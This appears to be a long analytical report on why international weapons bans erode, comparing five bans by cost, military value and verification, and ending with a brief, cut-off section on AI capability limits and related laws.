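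Under a plan disclosed in August 2026, Türkiye intended to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. The State Department told Congress about the plan, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which requires members to stop people under their jurisdiction from taking part in banned activities. A Bulgarian company that handled the shipment would pose a clearer legal problem than trucks crossing Germany. Press reports also described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another party, but researchers could not confirm the delivery.

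### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania was the only Baltic state in the convention. On 18 July 2024, its parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave, with four abstentions, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter when all countries follow them, which Russia did not. A briefing paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2024) also quotes him as saying that a country preparing its defence should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use.

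Other members' objections did not stop Lithuania from leaving. Mexico, which then held the treaty's presidency, expressed deep concern. At their annual meeting in September 2024, members urged Lithuania to reconsider and promised to "spare no effort" to prevent withdrawals, according to ICBL-CMC's *12 MSP to the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. But Lithuania had already given notice on 6 September, days before the meeting, and its exit took effect on 6 March 2025. According to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*, 47 countries formally condemned the decision. The treaty provides no penalty for leaving lawfully.

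According to the ICRC, no state had renounced a global humanitarian treaty before Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention. Withdrawals from the mine treaty followed within months. Lithuania's example may have made them easier for other states, though the same fear of Russia explains both its decision and theirs. No second state had left the convention by September 2026, but this is weaker evidence of its strength than it appears, because the other four states that left the mine treaty had never joined the cluster munitions convention.

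Vanuatu's membership took effect in March 2026, bringing the convention back to 112 members. Vanuatu is a Pacific island state without an army and is unlikely ever to want cluster munitions, whereas the state that had left borders Russia.

### Casualties and the Vientiane conference

The table compares the figures in the 2025 and 2026 editions of Cluster Munition Monitor. Casualties are for the calendar year before each edition.

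| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured | 314 | 1,063 |
| In attacks | 257 | 946 |
| By remnants | 57 | 117 |
| Countries that produce the weapon or reserve the right to | 17 | 18 |
| Countries with evidence of new production | 4 | 9 |

Casualties more than tripled to 1,063, of which at least 927 were in Ukraine (Mines Action Canada, 2026). All the recorded deaths and injuries from attacks occurred in Ukraine or Myanmar, neither of which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

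Part of the increase reflects a change in how researchers counted. The 2024 total, published in the 2025 edition, left out military casualties because the reports were unreliable. The 2025 total included people who were not civilians, who made up about 13% of the casualties whose status researchers knew. Removing that share would still leave about 920 people, nearly three times the 2024 total. The 2024 total was also too low, since about 40 reported attacks in Ukraine that year came with no casualty figures.

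The convention's members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. They agreed on a five-year action plan for clearance, help for victims and other work, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). They also condemned any use by anyone, the Cambodian demining chief reported. A draft declaration from July, published by the Convention on Cluster Munitions, regretted the first withdrawal and warned that it might set a precedent. The draft called on "the parties concerned" to investigate recent allegations but did not name Mali or any of the five confirmed users.

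Members have also fallen behind on clearance. MAG (2026) reports that deminers cleared more land in 2025 than in any earlier year, yet no member was on track to meet its clearance obligations by the time of the conference. Nine could finish by 2031 with enough money, but the United States froze its foreign aid in February 2025, and other large donors have begun to cut theirs.

### Does stigma reach non-members?

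Campaigners argue that the treaty restrains even users that have not joined it. The campaign group Article 36 expressed little doubt in *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs* that the convention had made use "much less likely", because any use brings international condemnation. Human Rights Watch (2015) also saw strong reactions to new use as a sign that the stigma was growing. If they are right, non-members should also have become less willing to make, sell and finance the weapon.

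Production offers limited evidence of restraint. Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, the same number as in Sanders-Zakre's 2018 comparison, and UN News reports that all of them except Argentina are parties to the treaty. Among states outside the treaty, the main signs of restraint were decisions about particular companies. Textron stopped production in the United States, and in 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had also stopped. But in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. There is no evidence yet of new production in the United States, although Cluster Munition Monitor reports signs that the US government plans it.

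Of the 18 countries that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, the researchers found evidence of recent production in nine: Russia, Poland, Romania, Israel, India, China, Myanmar and the two Koreas. The other nine are the United States, Ukraine, Türkiye, Greece, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Singapore and Brazil. Iran was one of four countries with evidence of new production a year earlier, and it fired cluster munitions in 2026, but it is not among the nine. The lists therefore depend partly on what researchers can find, and the rise from four countries to nine may overstate the change.

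In the decades before the convention took effect in 2010, at least 15 countries supplied cluster munitions to 60 or more others. No member is known to have made a prohibited transfer since then. But the war in Ukraine revived the trade among non-members. The United States has shipped cluster munitions to Ukraine, and there is evidence that North Korea supplied Russia. In 2024, Indian and South Korean companies promoted the weapons at an arms fair in France, although both the convention and French law forbid such promotion there.

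Investment figures are older and harder to interpret. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, found about $31 billion invested in producers in its 2017 report and about $9 billion in its 2018 report. Much of the drop probably came from large American companies leaving the business, since their shareholders were then no longer counted. Some member states, beginning with Belgium in 2007, have banned such investment by law, but members have not agreed on whether the treaty itself bans it.

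Votes at the United Nations also do little to predict what a government will do in a war. The General Assembly passes a resolution supporting the convention every year, and in December 2025 it won 138 votes, 25 of them from states outside the convention. Thailand, which had used cluster munitions in 2011, voted for the resolution in 2021, according to Cluster Munition Monitor, and used them again in 2025. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time in 2025, joining Russia.

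Some governments still behave as if cluster munitions were shameful. Mali denies using them, and countries named in press reports as suppliers to Ukraine have denied sending them. But the United States announced its shipments, and a Thai military spokesman confirmed his country's use, according to Mines Action Canada. Neither Russia nor any other government accused of using gas in recent decades has been as open about it.

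## Whether low cost predicted erosion

The argument that cheapness wears bans down has four premises:

- A lower cost puts the weapon within reach of more governments and armed groups.
- Some of them use it.
- Their use makes restraint costly for the ban's members.
- Members then break the ban or leave it.

Scharre and Lamberth write that widely available weapons are harder to control because more countries have to cooperate, which supports part of this argument. But the argument works only if each step follows from the one before, and in most of the five cases one step does not.

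### Where the chain breaks

Every army could afford expanding bullets when the 1899 Hague Declaration banned them, and hunters and police forces have bought them ever since. Nobody has proved that a party to the declaration issued them for battle, so wide ownership does not appear to have led to use in war.

Lasers are the best test because their price clearly fell after the ban. More people obtained powerful lasers, and some point them at aircraft. But there is no confirmed case of an army deliberately and permanently blinding soldiers with lasers, so treaty members have had no violation to respond to. Price may never have held armies back, since the US Army was ready to buy an expensive model in 1995 and the Pentagon cancelled it for other reasons.

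Lethal gas never became cheap in the relevant sense, because an effective programme still takes a great deal of skill and organisation, and most states that could have built one never tried. Tear gas is cheap, and police forces everywhere own it. If low cost eroded bans in the way this argument assumes, outsiders would use the weapon first and members would follow. But in Ukraine, Russia, a member, used tear gas when it was not responding to use by an outsider. Ukraine then had the strongest reason of any member to reply in kind, and no independent body has confirmed that it did.

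Cheap mines did spread to new users. Armed groups, which can make their own, recently used anti-personnel mines in ten member states. But this doesn't seem to have driven members away, because the five states that left face no such groups. They feared the Russian army, which already had vast stocks of mines. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine strengthened the case for leaving, but Finland would have needed to be able to stop Russian infantry even if Russia had no mines.

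Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions ban was not caused by the weapons spreading to many new owners, as they usually need artillery or aircraft and few countries have used them since the ban. Low cost mattered instead by making ageing American shells easy to give to Ukraine.

Price seems to affect how far a ban erodes once a government decides to leave, since Poland could hardly plan for so many mines if each were expensive. But mines were just as cheap during the quarter-century when no state left the treaty.

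### Scoring the five bans

A score of 0 on any of the four measures of erosion in this table means no clear loss since the ban, 1 means a limited or disputed loss, and 2 means a large loss. The scores are rough judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| | Expanding bullets | Chemical weapons | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
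| Price since the ban | Low, little change | Tear gas cheap; lethal programmes costly | Fell sharply | Low, little sign of change | Old stocks almost free to use |
| Military value | Low for rifles, higher for pistols | Low against protected troops | Low | High for a defender short of soldiers | High against spread-out targets |
| Lawful substitute | Good | Good in most battles | Good | Partial | Partial |
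| Users outside the ban | United States, in special operations | Syria before it joined; Islamic State | None confirmed | Russia, Myanmar, armed groups | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| Threat to members | Low | High for Ukraine | Low | High near Russia | High near Russia |
| Erosion in use | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erosion in arsenals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erosion in membership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
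| Erosion in scope | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The scores for bullets reflect that the United States bought hollow-point pistol rounds and that the war crime is narrowly defined. The mine treaty scores only 1 for arsenals because Poland and Finland have so far announced many more mines than they are known to have bought.

Falling prices did not predict erosion. Lasers are the only weapon that certainly became much cheaper, and their ban has the lowest erosion score. The mine and cluster munition treaties have the highest scores, and there is no sign that the price of either weapon fell much.

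Military value, the lack of a good substitute and a dangerous neighbour all fit the pattern of erosion better than low cost does, but each has counterexamples. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the mine treaty. Gas is of little use against protected troops, yet members have broken the ban on using it more often than any of the other bans.

The row on military value is also somewhat circular, because people judge a weapon's worth partly by whether armies insist on keeping it. That worth can change even when the weapon changes little. Finland gave up mines in 2012 and wanted them back by 2025 because its view of Russia had changed.

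### What five cases can show

The ban on expanding bullets has lasted 127 years and the ban on blinding lasers 31, so low cost alone does not guarantee that a ban will fail. However, five cases are too few to establish what makes bans fail.

If three of the bans (chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions) count as eroded and the other two as intact, a trait unrelated to erosion that applied to three of the five bans would have a one in ten chance of matching this pattern perfectly. Someone who tried five such traits, all unrelated to each other, would have a 41% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

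An ordinary army could also afford all five weapons in the sample, so they can't show whether bans on expensive weapons last longer. Other history gives little reason to assume so. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which were among the most expensive weapons of their day. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a critical history of American arms control, says Japan later built well beyond its permitted tonnage. In 2002, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences.

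Some possible causes also occurred together. Between 2022 and 2025, Russia invaded Ukraine, laid huge minefields there and showed how well they could slow an attack. Five governments then left the mine treaty, and comparing the five bans cannot show how much each of these events contributed to their leaving.

### Watts and Crootof on what states give up

Other explanations start from the weapon's usefulness and the politics around it. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve officer, names six traits that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon:

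- Effectiveness: states rarely give up a weapon that reaches enemies nothing else can reach, or that can win a war.
- Novelty: the record is mixed, though armies tend to distrust weapons that don't resemble earlier ones.
- Deployment: once many armies rely on a weapon they resist a ban, though they may accept limits on its use.
- Medical compatibility: weapons that cause wounds field hospitals can already treat tend to escape regulation.
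- Disruptiveness: weapons that threaten the existing balance of power nearly always reach the battlefield.
- Notoriety: a patient public campaign can make even a widely used weapon easier to ban.

Watts thinks effectiveness may be the most important factor, and he compares gas with fire to show why. Both can reach soldiers inside fortifications. Gas is expensive, acts slowly, lingers and can blow back on the user, and states banned it. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons cause terrible suffering but work well, and the law restricts their use only near civilians.

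Price is not a separate factor on the list, but it affects how widely a weapon is deployed. Watts notes that cluster munitions, because of their cost and technical complexity, were held by fewer and larger armies than mines were. A low price might therefore make a weapon harder to ban in the first place, because more armies would be used to having it and would resist giving it up. The mine treaty fits this idea poorly, since mines were cheaper and more widespread than cluster munitions, yet more states have banned them.

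More basically, the six traits mainly predict whether states will accept a rule, not how long they will keep it. Notoriety helps explain why so many countries signed the mine treaty, but not why five left, since the campaign against mines never stopped. Some traits also point in opposite directions for the same weapon. Watts cites blinding lasers both as a new weapon whose regulation states at first resisted and as evidence that states accept limits on weapons they have not yet deployed. He concedes that politics, culture or religion may matter more than any trait of the weapon.

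Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, looks for bans that states both adopted and obeyed, which comes closer to measuring durability. She reviews attempts to ban weapons and methods of warfare, from the crossbow to the blinding laser, and finds eight traits that seem to help. Four concern the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, it strikes indiscriminately, it works poorly, and armies can do the same job by other means. The other four are a clear and narrow rule, earlier rules on similar weapons, public concern, and enough commitment from the states that matter.

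Crootof finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, unique in what they could do. She names gas and mines as exceptions, since both had proved useful yet the bans on them had worked fairly well. Her evidence on mines included an American promise in 2014 to stop making or acquiring them, as a step toward joining the treaty. The United States has since dropped that plan and five members have left the treaty, so mines now look much less like an exception.

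State commitment is the weakest explanation on Crootof's list, because a ban whose members are strongly committed is almost by definition a successful one. But she also suggests a snowball effect, in which each new supporter makes it easier for others to join. The effect may also work in reverse, if Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention encouraged the exits from the mine treaty.

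She does not say how much weight each of the eight traits deserves, so a reader can explain almost any outcome afterwards by stressing the traits that fit.

### Desirability, feasibility and fear of a reply

Scharre and Lamberth reduce the list to two questions: whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can see if others comply, and how many countries have to agree. Cost affects the last of these, because a limit on a weapon that few countries can build needs fewer signatures.

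One analysis of arms control treats military value as the most important influence on whether states want a ban. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but states agreed to abolish gas while the nuclear powers keep their warheads because they find them far more useful.

Feasibility explains some failures that a weapon's value alone does not. In the early 20th century states agreed to limit how submarines and aircraft could attack, and at first they showed restraint in wartime. The limits collapsed when crews found them impractical to follow. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that forbidding a weapon outright usually works better than permitting it in some circumstances. Tear gas fits this, since governments allow it to police and forbid it to armies. The mine treaty fits less well, because it has lost members even though it forbids the weapon under all circumstances and leaves the complications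 to its definitions.

They argue that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars but have kept informal arrangements such as the Australia Group's export controls. They think fear of retaliation does more to restrain armies, and not only from using gas. One of their examples is the saw-edged bayonet that German troops carried in the First World War, a cheap weapon that no treaty named. The edge was meant for cutting wood but reportedly caused dreadful wounds. Germany withdrew the bayonet after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing prisoners found with it.

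Fear of retaliation in kind helps explain why the mine treaty was vulnerable. Russia was already using mines, so Finland could not lose any Russian restraint by leaving. But the claim about law is too strong for this case. The five governments gave notice and waited six months before leaving instead of ignoring the treaty, which suggests that they thought its legal force mattered.

The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes a wider kind of reciprocity, in which soldiers keep the rules partly so that others will see them as lawful and treat them accordingly. That motive fits Ukraine's reported restraint over tear gas better than fear does.

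### Morrow's study of the laws of war

The broadest statistical test of reciprocity is in the political scientist James Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), which examines wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War in 1991. For every pair of enemies, Morrow and his assistants rated how well each side followed nine sets of rules towards the other, including those on prisoners, civilians, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons.

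The ratings combined the severity and frequency of breaches. Of the 947 ratings based on historical evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% almost none. Morrow then used a model to estimate the chance of each level from the enemy's conduct, the treaties both sides had joined, their types of government, their relative power and the intensity of the war. He also applied a standard correction for the fact that each army's conduct can influence the other's.

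Armies tended to answer breaches with breaches. In more than 90% of cases, the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level. Morrow estimates that once one side had broken a rule, there was almost a five-in-six chance that the other would do so within five days.

Ratification by itself made almost no difference in the raw figures: 41% of states that had ratified the relevant treaty complied fully, against 40% of those that had not. It mattered when both sides had ratified, because each then responded more strongly to the other's breaches, which seems to have deterred some breaches. Pairs in which only one side had ratified had the worst records. Ukraine and Russia were such a pair on mines, and Finland and Russia would have been.

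Chemical and biological weapons had the best record of the nine. Among 102 pairs of enemies, neither side broke the rules in 79, only one side did in 14, and both did in nine. So when one side used these weapons, the other usually did not use them in return. This is consistent with the theory that fear of retaliation restrains armies, which predicts that they will use gas mainly on enemies who cannot retaliate.

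The result may still make the ban look more effective than it was. Morrow counted a side as compliant if specialist histories reported no use, and he assumed that every state could have made such weapons. A war between two countries that had no gas therefore counts the same as one in which both had it and chose not to use it.

He attributes the difference between rules to how much control commanders have. A soldier cannot release gas unless commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. This suggests that low cost could also weaken a ban by letting soldiers breach it without their government's approval. Expanding bullets come closest to this case, because a soldier can make one by filing down the tip of an ordinary bullet, yet that ban has largely held.

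The study does not measure price, and of the five weapons, it covers only gas separately. Its data end in 1991, before states adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention or the bans on lasers, mines and cluster munitions. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book that grew out of this work, Chilton adds that it leaves out civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states. He also warns that ratification is weaker evidence of a government's intentions when almost every government has ratified.

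### The case against arms control

Dodge, who writes for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, explains the failure of agreements differently. She argues that the United States has spent a century negotiating on mistaken beliefs, such as that talks improve relations between rivals or that others will copy American restraint. The mistaken belief most relevant to the five bans is that other states will comply.

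In her account, democracies follow treaties to the letter, while authoritarian governments exploit loopholes and then cheat. Leaders who signed a treaty have a political reason to play down violations, so the violator faces little penalty. She cites the strategist Colin Gray's argument that the hostility that makes arms control necessary is also the reason it must fail. She concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control as it has usually practised it. If it does negotiate, she wants a team of internal critics to advise on every negotiation and officials to set out the consequences of violations in advance.

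The five bans give Gray's argument some support. Syria kept or rebuilt part of its chemical arsenal after promising to give it up, and Russia kept a nerve agent it had never declared. The argument also fits the mine treaty better than price does, since states adopted the treaty in the relatively calm 1990s and members left when they feared war.

But the split between law-abiding democracies and cheating dictatorships is less clear than Dodge suggests. All five states that left the mine treaty are democracies, and so is Ukraine, which breached it. Russia, under inspection, destroyed the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Most of Dodge's examples concern warships and nuclear weapons, and she gets at least one wrong. She lists Germany among the countries that exceeded the Washington naval limits, but Germany was not a party to that treaty.

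The main reply to the sceptics is that a ban can be worth having even if some states break it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that partly successful agreements reduce suffering and civilian deaths, and that hardly any agreement has no violations. The mine treaty shows how much of a ban's effect can last. Even if Poland and Finland make all the mines they have planned, they will replace less than a third of those that treaty members destroyed, though members would have scrapped some of the destroyed mines without a treaty.

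Sceptics can argue that one-sided restraint may be worse than none, because it weakens the side that keeps the ban. Whether it weakens that side depends on how well it can defend itself without the weapon. The United States lost little by destroying its gas, since it had defeated a gas-armed Iraq with conventional weapons in 1991. Finland decided that it needed mines to defend against the Russian army, while Norway decided that it could manage without them.

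## Whether verification predicted durability

Sceptics such as Dodge blame cheating for much of arms control's failure. If they are right, bans that states can check should last longer than bans they can't. Verification here means any way states find out whether others are keeping a ban, from formal inspections to a surgeon's notes. It involves four questions: whether anyone can see a breach, whether they can attribute it, how soon they can do so, and what happens to the offender.

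| Ban | Can others see a breach? | Can they attribute it? | How soon? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | Sometimes, if investigators recover bullets or cartridges | Rarely, since soldiers can alter or buy their own | No proven breach to time | Possible war crimes trial |
| Chemical weapons | Use, usually; hidden stocks, often not | Yes in Syria; the OPCW has not done so in Ukraine | Months for the substance, sometimes years for the culprit | Sanctions, loss of voting rights or a council seat |
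| Blinding lasers | The injury, yes; the laser's purpose, rarely | Often, if the beam comes from a ship or base | At once for the beam, perhaps never for the intent | Diplomatic protests |
| Anti-personnel mines | Use, yes; hidden stocks, rarely | With difficulty where older mines remain | Days to decades | Criticism from other members |
| Cluster munitions | Use, usually; hidden stocks, rarely | Usually, since few forces can deliver them | Days to months | Condemnation |

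Verification did not predict durability. The bans on bullets and lasers have no inspectors but the lowest erosion scores, 2 and 0. The chemical ban, the only one of the five with an inspectorate, scores 3. The mine and cluster treaties rely mainly on members' own reports and score 4 each.

Inspections probably did not cause bans to erode. Governments demand inspections when they expect others to gain from cheating, and few armies saw much use for blinding lasers. Better verification would not have kept the five departing states in the mine treaty, because they left openly and Russia's mines were no secret.

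### Owning a weapon and using it

Bans on possession and bans on use need different kinds of checking. Outsiders can see little of a forbidden stockpile in peacetime, so checking for one requires access to a state's warehouses and laboratories. Use is easier to detect because the enemy has strong reason to report it and it usually leaves wounds, fragments and witnesses.

In Syria, attributing a chemical attack took less time than verifying the government's stocks. Within seven months of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, international investigators had blamed the government. But inspectors still had doubts about its declared stocks when it fell, 11 years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

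This helps explain how the bullets declaration has lasted without inspectors, since it forbids only the use of expanding bullets. But even their use is hard to prove, and armies' lack of interest in them probably mattered more.

Another drawback of checking for use is that the evidence comes after the harm. An army that has destroyed its gas needs time to replace it, and inspectors may notice, but one that has only promised not to fire its gas can break that promise within hours.

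### What inspectors give away

States could admit inspectors wherever outside evidence falls short, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of two rivals, in which inspections that reassure one side also make the other more vulnerable. For example, a visit that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base. If the inspectors learn enough, their government may prefer exploiting the information to keeping the agreement.

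The model sets two conditions for an agreement with inspectors. To illustrate them with invented figures, suppose countries A and B are dividing something worth 10 points a year. Each values next year's points at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole future is worth 100 points. Without a deal, an arms race would leave A with 65 points and B with 20, and waste the other 15. B can also try to arm in secret. Each year's attempt uses up 2 points and has a one-in-four chance of success, which would raise B's position to 60 points.

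A year of cheating is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.25 × (60 − 20) − 2 = 7 points to B. A can offer B at most the 15 points that the deal saves in return for complying. B loses those points if A catches it, or if the attempt succeeds and A sees the new weapon. If A's spies detect 20% of attempts, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) × 15 = 5.4 points. That is less than 7, so B would cheat and A would not sign. Without inspectors, A would need to detect about 36% of attempts to deter B.

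If inspectors would detect 60% of cheating but also learn where B keeps its air defences, A's prospects in a conflict would rise from 65 to 70 and B's would fall from 20 to 15. Cheating would then be worth 8.1 points to B, because B would have less to lose from a conflict. The expected loss would be 9.5 points, so B would comply.

B must also consider whether A would keep the deal. In the following year, A could exploit what it had learned, which is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 points to A. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.9 × (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20) − 2 = 25 points to B. With the current year's 10 points, which the two have already divided, the total is 98. Since 100 points are available, some division satisfies both, and B can accept the inspectors.

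If B's secrets were more valuable, the same visits might raise A's prospects to 75 and lower B's to 10. The total would then be 67.5 + 25 + 10 = 102.5, so no division of 100 points could satisfy both. B would refuse inspectors even if it had no banned weapons.

Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm. They also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether each side was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

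Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

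Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The naval treaties of the period needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. In the 1980s American and Soviet negotiators found a way to limit what inspections for intermediate-range missiles would reveal. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

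The theory accounts reasonably well for three of the five bans. Where cheating brings little benefit, as with bullets and lasers, weak monitoring can be enough. The chemical convention uses one of the remedies Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third party that reports on compliance and keeps other information secret. They warn that this works only if both sides trust the third party and believe that spies won't penetrate it.

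The model fits the mine treaty badly. It describes a bargain in which one rival rewards the other's restraint, but Russia never joined the treaty, so inspectors under it could not have told Finland anything about Russian mine stocks.

The theory also concerns whether states make agreements, not how long they keep them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the technical problem matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. A lightly monitored ban is not always empty. According to CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that states sometimes use such agreements to hedge against uncertainty.

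### Which technologies states can check

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks which technologies create this conflict between detection and secrecy. It examines 24 military technologies, some divided by period, for a total of 29 episodes.

Each technology was scored on two qualities. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when integration is high.

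| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Both |
| Low | Low, at least in the armed forces | 6 | 3, two of them with intrusive inspections |
| High | High in at least one sphere | 16 | All, though victors imposed 3 on defeated states |
| Low | High, at least in the civilian economy | 5 | 1, without inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

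The paper rates 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for its theory, which is generous. It counts motor vehicles as strong support, although there is no sign that states tried to limit them. It treats the lack of agreements on early rifles as neutral because armies had little use for the weapon. It also counts an agreement whether or not it lasted.

Chemicals and modern biotechnology have the same scores, since both have narrow military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are used throughout industry. But Vaynman and Volpe place only biotechnology in the dead zone. Factors the scores leave out may explain the difference. Many chemical companies were already used to government inspectors, and the industry helped negotiators write procedures that protected trade secrets.

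The two studies also differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles became easier to tell from space rockets, as the Soviet Union moved them into silos and built larger rockets for space. Both changes happened within a few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

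The next table places the five weapons using Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix. They did not code cluster munitions or expanding bullets, so those two placements are inferred from the nearest category.

| Weapon | Category | Distinguishability | Integration: military / civilian | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Chemicals | Low | Low / high | Appendix |
| Blinding lasers | Lasers | High | High / high | Appendix |
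| Anti-personnel mines | Conventional explosives | High | High / high | Appendix |
| Cluster munitions | Conventional explosives | High | High / high | Inferred |
| Expanding bullets | Rifles since 1840 | High | High / low | Inferred |

The scheme correctly predicts what kind of checking each ban has. Chemicals are hard to distinguish, and their ban has intrusive inspections, while the other four bans rely mostly on outside evidence or members' reports. An inspector searching for mines would have to enter ammunition depots full of other weapons, which helps explain why the mine treaty has no routine inspections. But the scheme does not predict durability. Lasers and mines have identical scores, yet the laser ban shows the least erosion and the mine treaty is tied for the most.

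The scores compare a weapon with similar civilian technology, but some bans depend on the difference between two weapons, such as a blinding laser and a dazzler, or a Claymore mine set off by a tripwire and one set off by a switch.

Expanding bullets raise a similar difficulty because police forces and hunters buy them too. If the bullets were classified separately, they would arguably belong in the dead zone, yet the ban on them has held up well. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice for such technologies, to manage behaviour instead of capabilities and accept that states can respond only after the damage is done. They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone as well.

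Price matters in this scheme because cheaper technologies spread into more uses, which increases their integration. Drones are the best example. Vaynman and Volpe code them as distinguishable until 2006, and a 1987 export control agreement restricted trade in them. Commercial competition then made small drones cheap and common, and proposals for new limits failed.

The export controls weakened too, as the United States moved some advanced drones out of the strictest category in 2020. Compared with any of the five bans, drones are better evidence that falling prices can make a technology harder to control. But these drones were advanced models, so low prices can't be the whole reason the controls weakened.

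### Detection without consequences

Critics of weapons bans often argue that detecting a breach protects nobody if the offender goes unpunished. This is nearly true in the numerical example. Suppose A would withdraw only 5 of the 15 points after catching B, perhaps because A needed B's help elsewhere. Even if detection were certain, B would lose only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, less than the 7 it gains by cheating.

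The history of gas warfare gives the critics considerable support, since Italy and Iraq faced few consequences for attacks that other governments knew about. The threat of American air strikes achieved more in Syria, which gave up its declared stocks, but the attacks continued.

Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Allies can penalize a violation by withdrawing support, even if the treaty itself imposes no penalty. Ukraine would risk this if it answered Russian tear gas with tear gas. Evidence collected for one purpose can also be used later for another, as when prosecutors use laboratory results to build a case against a commander.

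Reliable detection also protects states that have not broken a ban. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may still be punished. In 1941, German commanders dismissed weak evidence of Soviet gas attacks, and they could have started a gas war if they had been less cautious.

The speed of verification also matters because armies often answer a breach within days, as Morrow found. The OPCW's first laboratory findings from Ukraine came about two months after the attack at Illinka. That was soon enough to support sanctions but too late to calm an army deciding whether to retaliate.

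## AI capability limits and the falling cost of passing them

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability is falling severalfold each year, unlike the price of most of the five weapons, so a limit on AI would have to account for falling costs from the start.

An AI capability limit is a rule that changes what a developer must do, or may do, once a model or its training passes a stated level. There are four main kinds:

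- Thresholds for duties let a company build any model it likes but require extra work, such as safety tests, for models above a line.
- Approval rules keep a finished model off the market until a regulator or auditor accepts it.
- Limits on pace let capability rise, but only at a set rate or after a wait.
- Outright caps forbid anyone to pass a level, at least until some condition holds.

| Kind of limit | Example | Status in December 2026 |
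|---|---|---|
| Threshold for duties | EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | Law |
| Threshold for duties | California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | Law |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress |
| Limit on pace | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress |
| Limit on pace | Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Proposal by Dario Amodei |
| Outright cap | Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Bill in California |
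| Outright cap | Treaty banning training above 10²⁴ operations | Proposal by campaigners |

### The laws in force

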